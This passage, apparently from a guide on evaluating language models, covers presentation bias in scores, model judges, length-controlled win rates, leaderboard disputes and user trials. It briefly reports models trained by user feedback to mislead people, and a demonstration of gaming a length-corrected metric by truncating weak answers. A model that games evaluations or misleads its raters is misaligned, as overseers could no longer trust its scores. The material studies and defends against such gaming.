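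The figures from Wen and colleagues therefore measure how people judged those particular models, and are poor evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect. Chandna and colleagues still consider the general risk plausible, and note that developers of real products have trained misleading behaviour into models by optimising for user feedback.

### How much of a high score is presentation

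A short calculation shows how selection produces this result. Let an answer's score *S* be the sum of its quality *Q* and a surface bonus *B*, which comes from presentation alone. Assume that *Q* and *B* are independent and follow normal distributions with mean zero, and that *Q* has variance 1 and *B* has variance *v*. The expected quality of an answer with score *S* is then

E(*Q* | *S*) = *S* × Cov(*Q*, *S*) / Var(*S*) = *S* / (1 + *v*)

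If quality and presentation vary equally, *v* is 1 and presentation accounts for half of any lead in score. If presentation varies less and *v* is 0.25, its share falls to a fifth.

Suppose a developer generates 100 versions of an answer and keeps the one with the highest score. With *v* = 1, the winner's expected score is 3.55, about 1.77 from quality and 1.77 from the bonus. Choosing by quality would have given an expected quality of 2.51. Selecting on the flawed score still improves quality, but a developer who reads the 3.55 as quality overestimates the gain by a factor of two.

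Under the same assumptions, the correlation between score and quality is 1/√(1 + *v*), or 0.71 when *v* is 1. An evaluator might well accept a metric that correlates with expert judgement at 0.7, even though half of each lead in score would then come from presentation.

The correlation also depends on which models the evaluator compares. Suppose a newer group of models differs half as much in quality, so that the variance of *Q* drops to 0.25, while presentation varies as before. Quality then accounts for only a fifth of a lead, and the correlation falls to 0.45 with the same metric. Gehrmann and colleagues cite work by Peyrard and by Bhandari and colleagues, who found that summary metrics with good records disagreed with each other when the summaries were close in quality. A similar effect may explain that result.

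In the story experiment, cutting the text meant that the model's outputs could barely vary in correctness. The variance of *Q* was therefore near zero, and nearly all of the gain in score had to come from presentation. In other cases the formula is too optimistic, because real bonuses need not be normally distributed. If a few outputs contain a trick that earns a very large bonus, they will be selected first, though their quality may be no better than average.

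### When presentation is part of quality

Removing every surface cue from a score would also be a mistake. A parent who asks about a child's fever may need a dose, a maximum number of doses a day and a list of warning signs, which won't fit in ten words. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people's choices matched the reward models' most closely on list formatting, which suggests that readers liked lists even when the content stayed about the same. Hosking and colleagues found fewer factual errors in the more complex answers, so complexity was a sign of accuracy in their data.

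Tone can also help people judge whether an answer is right, and a confident tone misleads mainly when a model uses it for everything. Steyvers and colleagues compared the wording of explanations with the probability that the model assigned to its own answer. When they kept only the cases where unsure wording went with a low probability and confident wording with a high one, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

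Whether presentation should count toward a score depends on what the evaluation is meant to show. Numbered steps should count if the aim is to show that patients can follow a model's instructions, but not if it is to show that the instructions are medically correct.

Tasks with checkable results avoid much of the problem, because style doesn't affect whether a program passes its tests, a sum is correct or a proof checker accepts a proof. Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness, and those models misled people far less often when they were wrong. But checks can miss errors they don't cover. The students in their programming experiment wrote three to five tests for a typical program, whereas the benchmark had 34 on average, so wrong programs could pass the students' tests. A proof checker can also accept a valid proof of a theorem other than the one somebody needed.

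Much of what people ask of models has no such check. Ziems and colleagues point to GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations, as an example of testing beyond mathematics and code. To judge whether a letter to a grieving customer is tactful, someone still has to read it. Developers can also use language models as judges or collect users' votes, but both methods have their own biases toward surface features.

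### Signs that a score follows surface cues

An evaluator can look for several warning signs, most of them with data already at hand:

- Word count alone predicts the score almost as well as expert judgement does. This is a reason to look further, since longer answers may really be better on the task.
- The score changes when someone rewrites an answer without altering its content, or hardly changes when someone reverses a fact. Deleting the word "not" from 50 correct answers is a cheap way to test the second case.
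- A model's lead disappears when the evaluator compares only answers of similar length and format.
- Raters mark separate qualities up or down together, even where one of them can't have changed, as with the facts in the mismatched answers.
- Quick raters and careful experts disagree most about the answers that sound most certain.
- Scores rise from one version of a model to the next while a slower measure, such as experts' error counts or a set of tests that developers never used in training, stays flat.

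## Using model judges and user votes to compare outputs

When a task has no answer key, evaluators often find it easier to compare two outputs than to score one. In a *pairwise comparison*, a judge reads a request and two models' answers to it, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. The judge may be a person or a *model judge*, a language model that scores or compares other models' outputs.

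Model judges are cheap. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, puts the cost of one comparison by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-priced Google model, at about a tenth of a cent, a tiny fraction of the cost of an expert's check. Public votes are also cheap because voters are unpaid. A vote comes from a real user, but it records only which text the user preferred, so it still measures outputs.

### From comparisons to scores

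AlpacaEval uses a model judge to compare answers to a fixed set of 805 requests. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each request. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, then gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the tested model's *win rate*. The baseline's win rate against itself is 50%.

Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena, collects votes from the public. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Averaging each model's wins would be unfair, since some models face stronger opponents. The site instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives every model a score *R* such that

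P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

On the Elo scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of votes, and a 17-point lead to 52%. Elo ratings can rank two models that have never been compared directly, using their results against shared opponents. This assumes that strength is transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, A would beat C) and that the votes behind each score are a representative sample.

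### Testing a judge with answers equal in substance

An evaluator can test a judge for bias with two versions of the same answer, one with a surface cue such as headings and one without. If the versions are equal in substance, a fair judge should declare a tie or pick each version equally often. The bias score is

*b* = P(prefers the version with the cue) − P(prefers the version without it)

If a judge picks the version with headings in 60 of 100 pairs, picks the plain version in 20 and calls 20 ties, *b* is 0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40. When each tie counts as half a win, a model that always uses the cue has a win rate of (1 + *b*)/2, or 70% in this example, against an equally good model that never uses it.

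Soumik tested five judges between April and June 2025 with 375 controlled pairs. Some pairs presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold text and lists. Others contained an answer and a padded version of it, two identical answers, or answers from different models. The table gives *b* for formatting and length.

| Judge | Bias towards markdown | Bias towards the longer answer |
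|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first, was at most 0.04, although earlier studies had found it to be a serious problem.

The length figures are less certain. The model that wrote the padded answers made 16 of the 50 shorter than the originals, so the table counts which answer was actually longer. The paper also states that all five judges preferred shorter answers, which contradicts these figures. With only 50 pairs, chance could move a score by up to 0.28 in either direction, so the scores for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o are compatible with no length bias. All five judges could detect missing content in short answers. When Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, the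 judges chose the complete version 88% to 100% of the time.

Markdown may also make an answer easier to use, in which case a preference for it would be reasonable. The preference was strongest for subjects such as mathematics and weakest for creative writing, which fits that explanation. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions in 30 pairs, and they picked markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o picked it 53% of the time and the other four judges 73% to 97%. Two people are very few, one of them had designed the study, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Even so, the two Gemini judges picked markdown 33 and 40 percentage points more often than the two people did, which is probably too large a difference to be chance.

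Changing one cue without changing others is also hard. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, asked eight models to answer in one of 13 styles. A model judge compared each answer with a neutral one on all 13. In everyday conversation, asking for a friendly tone made the answers of six of the eight models seem less professional. On average, asking for one style moved the win rate on another 16.6 percentage points away from 50%. Some of this effect may come from the judge, since a single model made all the main comparisons.

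Cho and colleagues controlled length using a method that other evaluators can copy. They had each model write five neutral answers to a message, took the average word count, and asked for about that many words in every later answer to the message.

### What corrections gain

Soumik also tried several corrections on 400 human comparisons of answers from MT-Bench and on LLMBar, a set of trick pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive. With a simple prompt, the judges matched the human verdict on 58% to 66% of the MT-Bench pairs and the correct verdict on 67% to 84% of the LLMBar pairs. The table shows how many percentage points each correction moved those figures, from the least successful judge to the most successful.

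| Correction | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in both orders and declare a tie if the verdicts differ | +0.7 to +4.7 | −11.1 to −1.5 |
| Score five criteria along with the verdict | −1.0 to +2.2 | −8.0 to +2.0 |
| Reason step by step before the verdict | +0.2 to +7.3 | 0.0 to +13.0 |
| Combine all three | −0.5 to +11.5 | −13.0 to +4.0 |

The effect of asking a model judge to compare two outputs in both orders depends on how common real ties are. People declared a tie in 24% of the MT-Bench comparisons, but four of the five judges did so in only 3% or 4%. Asking in both orders produced more ties, some of which matched the human verdict. LLMBar has no real ties, so every extra tie there was an error.

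On MT-Bench, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still had statistically significant gains in agreement after Soumik adjusted for the number of comparisons. Their agreement rose most with the combined correction, by 11.5 and 7.5 points respectively.

A correction could improve a judge's agreement with people and still increase its bias. Under the combined correction, Claude Sonnet 4's bias towards markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and GPT-4o's bias towards length rose from −0.04 to +0.28. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the markdown bias of Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.49 and of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.60, but raised GPT-4o's length bias to +0.26. An evaluator who adopts a correction because it improves agreement therefore has to measure *b* again.

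### Whether the judge recognises substance

A judge that called every pair a tie would be unbiased but useless, so judges should be tested both for bias and for failure to detect differences in substance. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciStyleBench, a benchmark that tests for both. A language model rewrote each of 600 research ideas from conference papers in 15 ways. Some rewrites changed only the style, for example by making the idea sound more visionary or more certain. Others changed the substance by removing supporting detail, introducing a logical flaw or adding useful information. Judges scored each version on five qualities, including novelty and rigour.

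The benchmark has three metrics:

- The Style Bias Index is the average absolute difference between the score of a restyled idea and the score of a plain paraphrase. The published formula subtracts the score of a third version from both, but that term cancels out. Lower is better.
- The Substance Recognition Rate is the share of pairs in which the idea with better substance gets the higher score.
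- The Adversarial Win Rate is the share of pairs in which a strong idea in plain language scores higher than a weak idea in persuasive language.

Averaged across four general-purpose judges, the recognition rates for the three amounts of background literature were 0.566, 0.504 and 0.554. The metric counts a tie as a failure, so a rate of 0.504 does not necessarily mean that a judge was guessing. If a judge gave equal scores in 40% of pairs and reached 0.504, it would have been right in 84% of the remaining pairs. An evaluator needs the number of ties to know whether a judge is often wrong or uses too few distinct scores.

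Each metric can mislead when read alone, as three of the judges illustrate.

| Judge | Style Bias Index | Substance Recognition Rate | Adversarial Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenReviewer, with papers from the field | 0.078 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, no background | 0.308 | 0.510 | 0.630 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no background | 0.780 | 0.860 | 0.940 |

Of the three models, OpenReviewer, which was trained to review scientific papers, has the best bias score because it gave nearly everything the same mark. Qwen3.5-4B has the worst bias score but is by far the best at recognising substance.

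Telling judges to consider the influence of style barely helped, with averages of 0.581, 0.551 and 0.571. Ji and colleagues then trained a small model to describe each idea's style and add a warning for the judge. This raised substance recognition to 0.759 and the adversarial win rate to 0.899, but the bias index fell only to 0.501. The small model learned to identify the kinds of rewriting used in the benchmark, so it may help less with other styles.

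Some of the measured bias may also reflect real changes in substance, because two people checked a sample of the style-only rewrites and found that about 7% had changed the scientific content. Restyling still changed 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top 30, which matters to anyone who uses a judge to shortlist ideas.

### Judges that agree with people and still respond to style

The most recent judges in a published test of this kind appear to be those in *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, October 2026), a study of peer review. The study used 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 wrote a more confident and a less confident version of each paper, with instructions to keep the scientific content the same. Six models then reviewed every version separately.

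All six models gave the confident version the higher score 1.3 to 7.0 times as often as the cautious one, excluding ties, which were common. The preference, expressed as *b*, was +0.09 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, +0.12 for GPT-5.5 and +0.34 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one. Rewriting papers to resemble the English of native or non-native speakers made little difference, with *b* between −0.02 and +0.05.

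Much of the effect was a penalty for hedging. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the originals an average of 4.68 out of 10, the confident versions 4.58 and the cautious ones 4.17, so extra confidence did not raise this reviewer's scores. A reviewer arguably has some reason to treat the versions differently, because "the results may suggest" makes a weaker claim than "the results show". An automatic check of factual consistency also rated the cautious versions lowest, although their score rose when the researchers removed the hedging words.

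The same models agreed well with human reviewers on the original papers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured agreement as 1 minus the absolute difference between two scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.882 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.811 for GPT-5.5 and 0.791 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with 0.835 for one human reviewer against the others.

This measure is easy to do well on, because a reviewer that gave every paper an average score would also be close to most human scores. A harder test is whether the scores separate accepted papers from rejected ones. Given one of each at random, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would rank the accepted paper higher about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

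A model judge can agree well with human reviewers and still favour confident writing, because the effect on each paper is usually small. In 85% of pairs, the confident and cautious versions scored within one point of each other, a difference that matters mainly for papers near the acceptance threshold. Human reviewers may also favour confident writing. If they do, a judge with the same bias would agree with them more because of it, so agreement with people cannot rule out the bias.

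Newer models have come out since, and judges differ too much to assume that a new one behaves like its predecessor.

### Length-controlled win rates

Evaluators can also correct a judge's verdicts afterwards. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted the following equation to the judge's verdicts:

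P(model wins) = logistic( *a* + *φ* tanh(Δ/*s*) + *d* )

Here logistic(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), and *a* is the model's lead over the baseline. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, *s* is the standard deviation of those differences, and *φ* is the strength of the length effect. Because tanh flattens out, each extra word matters less than the one before. *d* adjusts for the difficulty of the request. To get the length-controlled win rate, the evaluator sets the length term to zero and averages over all requests.

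Suppose a model leads by 0.8 in log-odds, with 0.6 of that due to response length, and all requests are equally difficult. Its raw win rate is 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or 69%. Without the length term, its win rate is 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)), or 55%, so length accounts for nearly three quarters of its original margin over 50%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking GPT-4 Turbo for concise or detailed answers. Its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the gain was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). Arena's voters may also like long answers, so a closer match with their votes is weak evidence that the correction isolates quality.

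Developers can still influence the corrected score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing only the requested length moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. Dubois and colleagues tested deliberate manipulation by cutting GPT-4's weaker answers to a few characters, so that the regression would attribute its losses to length. The resulting answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large length effects only reduced this to 12.2%.

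The main objection to length control is that it removes credit for useful detail. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025) separates qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness, from the amount of information in an answer, which does. In its experiments, length affected verdicts by changing how much information the answer contained. If a longer answer about a child's fever wins because it includes the maximum dose, the model has earned part of the 0.6 in the worked example.

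The reply is that length control makes a narrower comparison, of which model does better at a given length. A model's usual length is partly a matter of instructions, since users can often get more detail by asking for it. Detail still counts at equal length, because an answer that includes the dose should beat one that fills the same space with padding. But the regression can only estimate this comparison, and it cannot distinguish information from padding. The same critical paper proposes comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length, so that the judge compares them directly. Evaluators who use the regression should also report the raw win rate.

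Similar regressions can adjust for other features, such as the use of lists. A judge's preference for its own answers needs a separate check. When Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same answers, Mistral Large got a win rate of 45.5% from itself, 32.7% from GPT-4 Turbo and 28.2% from Claude 3 Opus. Mistral Large also gave weaker models higher win rates than the other judges did, so part of the difference was general leniency. All three judges ranked the five models in the same order.

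### Style control in public votes

Arena's voters respond to presentation too. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, members of Arena's team, added four features to the site's regression: length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For length, they divided the difference between the two answers' lengths by their combined length. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520.

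With these controls, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length had the largest effect and formatting a much smaller one. Most of Soumik's judges showed the opposite pattern, so model judges and user votes may need different corrections.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate length from quality, because their data come from whatever answers the models happened to give. They propose randomised trials to separate the two.

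### The dispute over private testing

A leaderboard can also mislead when developers choose which model to enter. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the leaderboard, and users were puzzled because it seemed no better than models ranked below it. The press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* gives a likely reason. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality", so the ranking was for a slightly different model from the one users could get.

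Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that a few companies could test many private versions on the site and publish only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before the Llama 4 release and 10 from Google. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

The highest score among several versions of a model tends to be too high, even when the versions are identical, through the same selection effect as keeping the best of 100 answers. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. With that margin of error, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high, which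 corresponds to winning 53% of votes against an equally good model. The paper also simulates versions that differ in quality, but it reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, so neither figure is safe to quote.

The operator, LMArena, disputed the criticism. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* states that selection bias vanishes quickly as new votes arrive. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, LMArena particularly rejected the idea that entering several versions automatically brings an advantage. It also said that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison replied that this missed the main point because a company could still test dozens of versions, release the highest scorer and leave the other scores unpublished.

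When a company tests several versions of a model and picks the one voters prefer, new votes correct for luck in that choice because they are independent of the votes that led to it. They do not correct for a real difference in appeal. If one of 27 versions pleases voters more because it is chattier, further votes will confirm its lead. Its score will then accurately measure what voters like, but it will be poor evidence about qualities they cannot check, such as factual accuracy.

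Private testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, compared with a combined 29.7% for 83 models with openly available weights. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated benchmark built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. This shows how much a company could gain from such data, but not that any company trained on it.

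The rules that the operator announced in its reply allow every company to test several versions before release. If a company tests more than 10 at once, the leaderboard marks the released model's score as provisional until the model has collected another 2,000 votes. LMArena also commits in its leaderboard policy to keep the ranking code open and release voting data so that outsiders can check the calculations. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to go further by publishing the score of every version that a company tests and setting a public limit on private versions, for example three at a time.

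### Checklist for accepting a judge

A judge that is good enough for one task and set of models can be unsuitable for another. The following checks also apply to judges that score simulated conversations.

1. Record the exact version of the judge and its prompt, and repeat the checks when either changes. Some of the model names that Soumik used can point to a newer version without notice.
2. List the surface cues on which the compared models differ, and decide which of them count as quality for the claim.
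3. For each cue that should not count, collect pairs equal in substance, and have people confirm that they are equal. About 400 pairs keep the margin of error on *b* within 0.1, even if the judge never declares a tie.
4. Show every pair in both orders. Turn conflicting verdicts into ties only if real ties are common in the material.
5. Add pairs with a known difference in substance, including some in which the worse answer has the better presentation. Count right verdicts, wrong verdicts and ties separately.
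6. Compare the judge with experts on the same kind of material, and the experts with each other. Check whether the judge puts answers in the right order as well as whether its scores are close.
7. Compare the bias with the lead that the judge has to detect. With *b* = 0.10, a cue can produce a 55% win rate by itself, so a 54% win rate for the model that uses the cue is no evidence of better substance.
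8. Report win rates with and without style control. If the two give different winners, read a sample of the comparisons before naming either.
9. If developers have trained or selected a model on the judge's verdicts, confirm the result with experts who have not seen those verdicts.

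## Running a study with people who use the model

An evaluator has to observe people working with and without a model to find out whether they do better with it. The evaluator must choose the participants and how many to include, the task, the comparison and what to randomise. Two trials illustrate most of the difficulties. In one, University of Oxford researchers asked members of the public to assess medical symptoms with or without a chatbot. In the other, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, timed experienced programmers with and without AI tools.

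### Participants

A study's participants should resemble the people its conclusions are about, because how much a model helps depends on what its user already knows. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a model found the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Members of the public in the Oxford trial got no such benefit. This may be because medical students know which symptoms matter and can recognise a poor suggestion, but the two trials also used different cases.

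People who volunteer for a study may differ from people who don't. *More than Decision Support* (2026) followed 25 patients, all of whom had already used language models for health or well-being. That sample suits a study of how such patients use chatbots, but it can't show how a chatbot would affect people who have avoided them. An evaluator can check for this problem by comparing participants with the target population on age, education and experience with AI, and by counting how many people declined or dropped out of each group.

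### Automated answers in online panels

Many evaluators recruit through online panels such as Prolific, whose members complete studies for small payments. Some participants may be programs, or people who get their answers from a chatbot.

Bots seem to be rare on most survey panels. *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that a study funded by Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers suspect that the flagged responses came from older scripted bots, because they were poor, while chatbots the researchers ran on the same survey outperformed people on nearly all measures.

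The political scientist Sean Westwood, who had shown that chatbots could complete such surveys, objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and doesn't let outsiders test its detector. The detector flagged none of the 124 surveys that people had completed, but with a sample of that size, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.4%. Its results therefore can't show whether the better panels have a few automated respondents or none.

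Screening questions that remove AI agents also remove some real people. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video attention check, compared with 17% of AI agents. In a sample of 990 people and 10 agents, the check would remove about 20 people and 8 agents.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people on Prolific get help from a chatbot. The study matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 workers with their Prolific records. ChatGPT had contributed to 1.0% of 712,930 submissions. Of the workers, 68% had used it at least once, but 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 in which the visible instructions banned AI. About half of the assisted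 submissions involved ratings, choices or other fixed answers, which Prolific's optional detector does not check.

The true rate could be higher, since workers may have used other chatbots, or lower, since everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly. It is also an average over more than 127,000 studies, and people have more reason to cheat in a trial that asks them to do a hard task without AI. If a share *c* of the control group uses a model anyway and benefits as much as the treatment group does, then

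measured effect = (1 − *c*) × true effect

If 1% of the control group uses AI against the rules, the measured effect shrinks negligibly. If 10% do, an effect of 0.40 standard deviations shrinks to 0.36, which matches a simulation that Sehgal and colleagues cite. Researchers can detect this cheating with screen recordings or by asking participants about AI use without putting their payment at risk.

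### The task and the outcome

Researchers can set everyone the same task or let people bring their own work. A set task is easier to score, but it may suit the model unusually well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), the report of METR's first trial, discusses an experiment in which programmers with an AI tool were 56% faster at writing a basic web server. That task probably resembled a lot of the model's training data.

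Results can also depend on a few cases. In one case in the rheumatology trial, 85.3% of students with a model found the right diagnosis, and none of the students without one did. A different selection of diseases could have produced a much smaller gap, so evaluators should report the results for each case separately.

The study should measure an outcome that the tool can't inflate. Programmers with AI may produce more lines of code because the AI writes longer code, or complete more changes because they split their work into smaller pieces. METR had programmers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it, and then measured how long the task took.

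### The comparison

A study without a comparison group can find problems but can't measure a benefit. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a clinic study in which doctors watched every conversation. The doctors never had to stop a conversation under the study's safety rules, but they stepped in to correct or supplement up to six conversations. Because the study had no comparison group, we can't tell whether the patients gave better histories than they would have given a nurse.

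Sometimes researchers can't make the natural comparison. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini with 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces. The study could not include a group that received ordinary care, because doctors were scarce and reluctant to let anyone record their consultations, so everyone got the chatbot and a random half also got short training videos on how to use it.

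Evaluators scored the conversations for how aware participants were of their health needs. The average was 2.95 with training and 2.34 without. This is good evidence that the training videos changed the conversations, but not that the chatbot is better than a doctor or a search engine.

The most useful comparison is often with whatever people would normally use, but what they normally use changes over time. When the Oxford researchers collected their data in 2024, most of the control group used search engines or health websites, and AI summaries in search results were still uncommon. A control group given the same instructions today would include more people who use AI, so the trial would compare groups that differ less in their AI use.

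### Randomising people or tasks

The Oxford researchers randomly assigned each participant to use either a chatbot or the usual sources. METR randomised tasks instead of people, so the same programmer did some work with AI and some without.

Randomising tasks rather than people puts a fast programmer's work in both conditions, so a small group can give a useful result. But the conditions can affect each other. Someone who learns a fact from a chatbot still knows it during the next task, and someone who works on two tasks at once can't easily tell how long each one took. Participants may also abandon tasks in the condition they dislike.

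Randomising people avoids most of these problems but requires more participants, and those who dislike their condition may leave the study. Under either design, a difference between conditions in how many tasks go unfinished or how many people leave is a warning sign.

### The number of participants

For an outcome that is either right or wrong, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

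*n* = 16 *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the average share of right answers and *d* is the difference the evaluator wants to detect. This gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real. Raising the share from 43% to 48% is a gain of five points, and detecting it takes about 1,600 people per group. The Oxford trial had 600 answers per group, enough to detect a difference of about eight points. Most of its participants gave two answers each, so its real precision is slightly lower, because a careful person tends to be careful both times.

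Rare harms are difficult to rule out with small samples. If doctors stop none of 98 conversations, the true share that need stopping could still be about 3%.

Small subgroups can be even more misleading. In METR's first trial, AI seemed to speed up work by about 25% among programmers with over 50 hours' experience of Cursor, an AI code editor, but that subgroup had only one person in it. After publication, a second programmer admitted misreporting over 100 hours of earlier experience, and adding that person's tasks to the subgroup moved the estimate to about zero.

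### What participants know

People in a study know whether they have a chatbot, whereas participants in a drug trial can take a placebo without knowing it. Several programmers in METR's study said that being in an experiment sometimes led them to overuse AI. People without the tool may feel disappointed and make less effort.

Researchers can still conceal some information. The Oxford participants didn't know which of three models they were using, and doctors had decided the right answers in advance. Expectations most affect what participants report about their own performance, so it is safer to measure an outcome that somebody else can check.

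### The Oxford medical trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, February 2026) reports the Oxford trial. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care, choosing from five options that ranged from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have.

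The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific and paid each £2.25. They randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use any source they would normally use at home. Most participants worked through two scenarios. For each, they chose a level of care and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Naming any condition on the doctors' list counted as a success.

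The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions directly.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
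| Participant picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group did better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times those of the people with a model (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If 33% of the people with a model succeeded, an odds ratio of 1.76 would mean about 46% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a level of care, though the trial could have missed a benefit of a few percentage points.

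Part of the loss occurred because participants told the models too little about the patient. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and in nine of those the participant never added more. In a scenario about gallstones, for example, one person didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

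The models also made mistakes. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues give this as an example of inconsistency, but the advice may have differed because only the second participant said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of bleeding around the brain.

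Participants also left some of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

Two tests without human participants failed to predict these results. In the first, the researchers gave the models 236 questions from medical licensing exams about the same conditions. The models usually reached the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% where participants succeeded less than 20% of the time. Some of this mismatch may be noise, since only six questions concerned tinnitus and ten concerned bleeding around the brain. In the second test, GPT-4o played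 the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

### How far the Oxford result applies

The participants worked from written scenarios instead of their own symptoms, which could make the models look either worse or better than they would in real use. A person with real stomach pain knows where it hurts without rereading a description, and has more reason to get the answer right. But real patients may also be frightened, and they still don't know which symptoms matter to a doctor. The researchers used scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk, and recommend moving to more realistic tests once models succeed on scenarios.

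Low pay may have led some people to type whatever came to mind, which would lower all the success rates. Low pay is a weaker explanation for the gap between groups, because the control group received the same pay. Still, a long chatbot reply may take more patience to read than a health website, so hurried participants might get less from the chatbot.

Dropouts probably don't explain the result, since each group lost between 20 and 30 people after the task began. Technical faults probably don't explain it either. The researchers replaced 98 people because GPT-4o or Llama 3 had failed to respond, but Command R+ was unaffected and its users did no better.

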